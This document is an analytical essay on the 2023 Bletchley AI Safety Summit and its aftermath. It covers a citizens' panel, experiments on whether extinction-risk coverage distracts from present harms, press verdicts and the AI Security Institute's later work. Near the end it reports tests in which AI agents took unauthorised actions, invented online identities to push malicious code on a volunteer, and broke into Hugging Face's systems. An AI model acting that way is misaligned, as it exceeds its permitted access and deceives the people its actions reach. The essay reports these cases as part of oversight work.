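Connected by Data also tried more carefully to find out what the public would think of the debate. Its People's Panel on AI was a deliberative study, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' panels by lottery, contacted people on an opt-in list, and more than 490 expressed interest. The foundation drew a random sample of 12, balanced for gender, age, ethnicity, location and experience of AI, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023). Eleven took part in the four days in London.

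The panel met first for two hours on Zoom. In London, its members attended Fringe sessions, tried out AI tools, questioned experts (one of them from the government's technology department) and watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary from the first day. By Thursday they had spent about six hours discussing AI, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), and they used Friday morning to write their recommendations. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists seven:

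1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global South;
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the centre of decisions;
3. a programme to raise awareness of AI across society;
4. training to help workers adapt, perhaps funded by employers;
5. a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on;
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs;
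7. transparency from everyone involved, for example through records like an aircraft's black box that investigators could open after a failure.

The panel's concerns partly overlapped with those of both the unions and the people most worried about extinction. Its members wanted to hear more about AI's current harms, particularly through social media, and about climate change. They also wanted practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, and were glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of safety.

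A panel of 11 people is too small to show what the public thinks. Even if eight of 11 people drawn at random from the whole population agreed, the true share could plausibly be between about 39% and 94%. This panel was less representative than a random sample, because its members came from a list of people willing to be contacted and had then volunteered for a week of discussion about AI. Their recommendation of more public involvement is therefore unsurprising. The organisers and one of the funders, the Mozilla Foundation, also had a stake in the result, because Connected by Data had coordinated the letter to Sunak and Mozilla had signed it.

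In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies report that the panel's main emotion at the start was fear, and that members became more hopeful as they learned what current systems cannot do. Learning might explain the change, but there was no comparison group, and spending a friendly week in London could also have improved their mood.

Even a small panel is good evidence that such an exercise is feasible. The organisers designed and delivered this one in six weeks (Connected by Data, 2024), and participants who had known little about AI on Monday made specific recommendations by Friday. The government had almost five months between announcing the summit and opening it, so it could have included a citizens' panel in the official programme.

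### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

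They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI respectively. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, along with existential risks and benefits. The experiments used three measures:

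- capability, meaning how likely AI is to cause the harm or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, meaning how probable the harm is within ten years;
- impact, meaning how significant the harm would be if it happened.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effects on those ratings. The values in the last column are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

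| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

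Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction to what the distraction claim predicts, although only one of the six is statistically significant. The exception is the impact rating in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce this fall. Its margin of error, calculated from the unadjusted P value of 0.45, runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among its American participants. But only the second experiment had British participants, and the paper reports its two countries together, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

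Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two about equal in potential impact.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. The experiments don't support that, because they measured responses to a handful of headlines, while the critics were complaining about months of news coverage and political speeches. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, so the ratings may miss a change in which risk they would put first.

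### British opinion in 2023 and since

Polls give a rough idea of how people responded outside an experiment. In the week of the summit, 18% of Britons told YouGov that their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures had barely changed since an earlier poll, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

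Fear of extinction from AI had nonetheless grown. When YouGov asked people in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% included robots or AI, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a ten-point rise. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) found that one in five people thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction. The polls fit the experiments fairly well, in that more people came to see AI as a threat to survival, but everyday effects still came to mind most often.

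The public seems to have liked the idea of the summit more than its critics did. In a Savanta poll reported in PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*, most respondents thought it was important for the UK to host the summit. More than half also thought large technology firms had too much influence over AI policy, which was one of the complaints in the union letter.

Everyday worries were still prominent in 2026. Researchers at King's College London surveyed over 4,500 people in the UK, and most feared that AI would destroy more jobs than it created (Desmarais, 2026, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*). One in five expected AI to cause civil unrest (King's College London, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*). The headline findings concern work and society rather than extinction, so they do not show whether fear of extinction has grown since 2023.

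### Readers, agendas and budgets

None of this settles whether the summit distracted the government. A reader can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about biased algorithms, but a summit has limited hours and a department has limited staff. Time spent on loss of control at Bletchley was not available for discussing unfair dismissal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, draws the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

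The American laws that Swoboda and colleagues cite are more relevant than any survey because they record what politicians did. They show that politicians kept acting on present harms while extinction was in the news, but not how much more those politicians would have done otherwise, and they reveal little about Britain. A better test would measure how much money, staff and parliamentary time Britain gave to problems such as workplace surveillance and biased decisions before and after 2023, and compare the change with that in similar countries that emphasised extinction less. Later summits moved away from safety, which allows another rough check. If existential risk had been crowding out present harms, governments should have done more about those harms once existential risk took up less of the agenda.

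## Press verdicts, the Musk conversation and the later record

After closing the summit on 2 November, Sunak hurried to Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London, to interview Elon Musk on stage. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, owned X and had launched an AI company, xAI, that July. They talked for about 40 minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, and X broadcast the conversation. A New Statesman reporter wrote that journalists sat in the back rows and could not ask questions, and called it a "fawning, softball interview".

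Musk predicted that AI would eventually be able to do everything, so people could work if they wanted to but nobody would need a job. Seal (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* that Musk expected people to struggle to find meaning in life as a result. He thought AIs could become great friends to people, including his son, who had trouble making friends. He also warned about humanoid robots and wanted AI systems to have an off switch, in case a software update made them less friendly.

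Musk was supportive on policy. He joked that government testing would be annoying, but said "having a referee is a good thing", and he told Sunak that the summit would have been pointless without China. xAI had signed up to the testing agreement, so Musk was endorsing checks on his own models. But when he signed a letter earlier that year calling for a pause in advanced AI development, some critics suggested that he wanted time to catch up with OpenAI.

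Most of the criticism fell on Sunak. Gill called the conversation "oddly deferential" in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. He objected that Sunak left Musk's claims about work and friendship unchallenged and sought his approval for inviting China. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, called the interview bizarre and a mistake, because technology executives have a financial conflict of interest over regulation. Even Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who strongly defended the summit, called the interview "silly".

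Hardly anyone defended the Musk interview at length. A favourable article, The Spectator's *Sunak’s Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023), dismissed the "predictable barbs" about it without discussing it further. The interview can't have weakened the summit's agreements, which governments and companies had already made, but it may have reduced their publicity. Stacey (2023), in *Labour accuses Sunak of angling for a post-No 10 job*, reported that Musk's remarks pushed the testing agreement out of the news. Gill, who like Stacey did not count stories, instead remembered prime-time coverage of driverless cars and cures for cancer that would have pleased Sunak.

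### Two jobs at Anthropic

According to the headline of Stacey's article, Labour accused Sunak of already looking for his next job. In 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to the AI company Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' new jobs, considered whether the post could be a reward for his actions in office. Its *Business appointment application* (2025) found "no suggestion" that he had acted in expectation of the role. He had met Anthropic once as prime minister, at a roundtable with other companies, and said it approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. He planned to donate his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

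The committee based this finding on information from Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office, and it acknowledged that some of his policies could be seen as helping companies like Anthropic. It barred him from lobbying the British government for the company until July 2026, two years after he left office. Labour was right that he might take a technology job, but the letter contains no evidence for the party's accusation about his motives in 2023.

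Matt Clifford, who had organised the summit as Sunak's representative, also went to Anthropic. He had joined the AI Safety Institute's advisory board the day after the summit, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). In 2026 he became Anthropic's international affairs lead while chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah MP, described the job as lobbying and saw "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford gave up the ARIA post five days after joining Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

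Both appointments make the worry about regulatory capture harder to dismiss, because the institute Sunak launched at Bletchley tests Anthropic's models. But neither appointment is evidence that Anthropic shaped the summit.

### Success compared with what

Commentators who agreed on the facts still reached opposite verdicts, largely because they compared the summit with different things.

Gill compared the summit with what seemed likely two weeks earlier. The government had organised the event quickly, important guests confirmed late, and American announcements risked making Britain look unimportant. He put the testing agreement, the institute, the scientific report and the promise of more summits at "the upper end of plausible outcomes". But he considered the achievements narrow and thought British influence over AI might already have peaked.

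Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, judged the summit against the alternative of not holding one. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that governments had let the internet grow without security in mind and were still dealing with the consequences, and that nobody had been offering to hold a better event. He conceded that the agreements were thin on detail and suggested that "conference" was a more accurate word than "summit". His comparison is a little generous, since the G7's code of conduct and Biden's executive order came out the same week through other processes. The comparison is stronger with regard to China, which had no part in either.

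*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged the summit by whether governments had committed to anything new. It dismissed the Bletchley Declaration as "commonplace platitudes" that added nothing to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states had adopted in 2021. This undersells the Declaration somewhat. The UNESCO text came a year before ChatGPT, whereas at Bletchley China and the United States jointly acknowledged that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm. The article was more hopeful about the testing agreement, provided the companies really cooperated and testing started soon enough to be useful.

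ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* found no steps towards regulation. It quoted Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who expected the Declaration to have no real effect on how governments regulate AI. She saw more substance in the EU's planned AI Act, the executive order and the G7's work.

The Spectator published a critical article and a favourable one within a day. *Sunak’s AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023) pointed out that nobody could enforce a voluntary testing agreement, and that it would take many more summits to know whether the agreement meant anything. The favourable article treated getting Washington and Beijing to sign the same text as a feat of diplomacy, and predicted that Bletchley might look prescient within a year. These positions are compatible, since a government can succeed in a difficult negotiation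 and still produce a text that binds nobody.

The Oxford academics disagreed more deeply. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, credited the summit with concrete results, including the institutes and the scientific report, and with recognising that governments need to monitor how companies develop models as well as how they release them. He also noted that it had not produced an agreed route to international standards. Brent Mittelstadt thought it was closer to a step in the wrong direction. He argued that researchers had spent a decade working out technical and legal remedies for existing harms, and that the government was ignoring them by calling for more research on frontier AI. Véliz's verdict depended on whether a binding international agreement followed.

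Felipe Thomaz, a marketing professor, called the summit and the executive order the result of a successful lobbying campaign by the largest companies. He said governments would now require approval before a product's release, which would keep small competitors out. The Bletchley agreement contained no such requirement, so his argument applies much better to proposals for compulsory licensing than to the summit.

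### A standard set in advance

Most of these commentators chose their standard after they knew the result. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, set his beforehand. Andrea Miotti worked at Control AI, which campaigns against extinction risk, and at the AI company Conjecture. He described three possible grades of outcome:

- **Insufficient:** governments endorse voluntary measures that don't address extinction risk, leave companies to govern themselves and let them keep building larger models.
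- **Adequate:** everyone attending acknowledges that frontier development poses an extinction risk. They agree in principle to limit it, to require proof of safety before companies develop or deploy very advanced systems, and to work towards an international regime.
- **Excellent:** leaders agree to concrete limits on the scale of models, commit to ending the race to artificial general intelligence and recognise the urgency of an international regulator.

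By these grades the summit was insufficient. The Declaration mentions catastrophic harm but not extinction, every measure was voluntary, and nobody agreed to limit anything. The bottom grade doesn't fit completely, because Miotti also expected a failed summit to end without common principles, and the governments did agree on some. Participants also discussed requiring proof of safety in some circumstances, but this appears in the chair's summary only as a suggestion, well short of an agreement in principle.

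Miotti judged the summit by what he believed was necessary, while Gill judged it by what was achievable. Even an "adequate" result would have required China and the United States to accept limits on their own leading companies at a first meeting, so Miotti's grade is a poor measure of how well Sunak's team negotiated. For readers who accept his view of the danger, it is still a reasonable measure of whether the summit dealt with that danger.

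Some people who shared his fears judged the summit differently. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the Declaration neglected existential risk but still called the event a success, because more summits would follow and the biggest AI companies had published safety policies for it. The author valued those policies because outsiders could now compare them and press for improvements. Miotti had attacked this kind of policy in advance, arguing that it treats a model as safe until testers prove otherwise, and that a company could abandon its own policy if it judged a competitor to be more dangerous.

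The policies were incomplete. The University of Cambridge described a rapid review that compared six large companies with the practices the government had recommended just before the summit. None of the companies followed every practice, and Meta and Amazon did worst.

### Did the companies let the testers in?

By 2026 the largest laboratories were cooperating. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute access to recent core models before their release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Those are three of the ten companies and laboratories in the Bletchley agreement, and Narayan's statement does not show what the other seven were doing.

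Later that month the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm to anyone. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they do show that government staff were examining powerful models closely enough to find serious misbehaviour, which was the institute's purpose.

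In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, roughly the opposite of what civil society contributors to the AI Fringe had asked for. The institute has since published its first public report on frontier AI trends, which the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), in October 2026 the institute was testing the newest generation of models and helping to plan for emergencies involving AI agents.

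Access still depends on the companies' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when the government's safety assessment differs from their own.

### The scientific report

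Bengio's team published an interim version of the promised review in May 2024 and the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in January 2025. The report discusses loss of control cautiously, offering limited support to readers who wanted the summit to endorse or dismiss their fears. It explains why some researchers think the result could be human extinction, but notes that they have described the route to catastrophe only in broad terms. It adds that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

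In May 2024, just before the next summit, Bengio and 24 other scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They argued that governments had taken promising first steps, but that these fell far short of what rapid advances in AI might require. They also estimated that only 1–3% of AI research publications were about safety. Six months was a short time to produce new laws or institutions, but the criticism is significant because Bengio, the paper's lead author, was running one of the summit's main projects.

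### The missing law

Sunak did not promise legislation at Bletchley, so the lack of it breaks no summit commitment. Labour's 2024 manifesto, however, promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from a British society for technology lawyers, reports that ministers agreed AI needs its own legislation and promised to give the institute a basis in law.

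Ministers had not introduced a bill on AI safety by October 2026, according to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given them powers to make rules about AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used these powers. That month, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government still could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. The MPs' report in November listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a dangerous release.

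### Four more summits

The summits continued after the government that had promised them left office. South Korea and Britain co-hosted one in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhipu's participation partly answered the question, raised in the Lowy Institute's article, of where Chinese companies would fit in. France held its summit in February 2025, about three months later than planned, and India hosted another in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will hold the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

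The subject of the summits changed after Bletchley. France called its event the AI Action Summit, and India called its event the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. The British defence think tank RUSI concluded in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the series might no longer play the role envisaged at Bletchley, and suggested a narrower effort on security risks. The motto for the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", as La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports, and the organisers want reliable, responsible AI to be one of two priorities.

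Britain did not clearly do more about present harms once the summits stopped concentrating on safety. The government told its institute not to focus on bias and left its new powers over AI-generated content unused. This is weak evidence against the claim that extinction risk had been crowding out attention to those harms. However, economic growth had become a much bigger theme of AI policy by then, and it could have crowded out that attention just as effectively.

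### Which verdicts held up

The commentators who doubted that anyone could enforce the agreements have proved the most accurate. Three summits after Bletchley, the testing agreement has had some effect, since three leading laboratories give the institute early access, but they do so voluntarily. The Lowy Institute's article was right that testing held more promise than the Declaration. Bennett's forecast also looks sound for Britain, which still has no law on frontier models. ITPro's "hollow" now seems too harsh for an event that led to a working institute, a major scientific review and a continuing series of summits.

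The Spectator's prediction that Bletchley would look prescient came true, though later than the magazine expected. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The summit's organisers had focused on a risk that turned out to be practical, but had not given anyone the power to do much about it.

It is too early to judge Gill's suggestion that British influence had peaked. Britain holds the G20 presidency for 2027, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, urges it to use the position to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI. He adds that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.

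It is harder to say how much of this record resulted from the summit. The scientific report and the later summits are the clearest cases, since governments agreed to them at Bletchley. The institute is a less clear case, because the government might have made its existing taskforce permanent anyway. Companies have their own reasons to let skilled outsiders test their models, including the chance to fix faults before customers find them. Britain and the United States have also changed governments since 2023, and the models have become far more capable, which would have forced ministers to pay attention with or without the summit. The same caution applies to the failures. Labour won an election on a promise of binding rules and then did not introduce them, which is hard to blame on a summit that Sunak held eight months before he left office.
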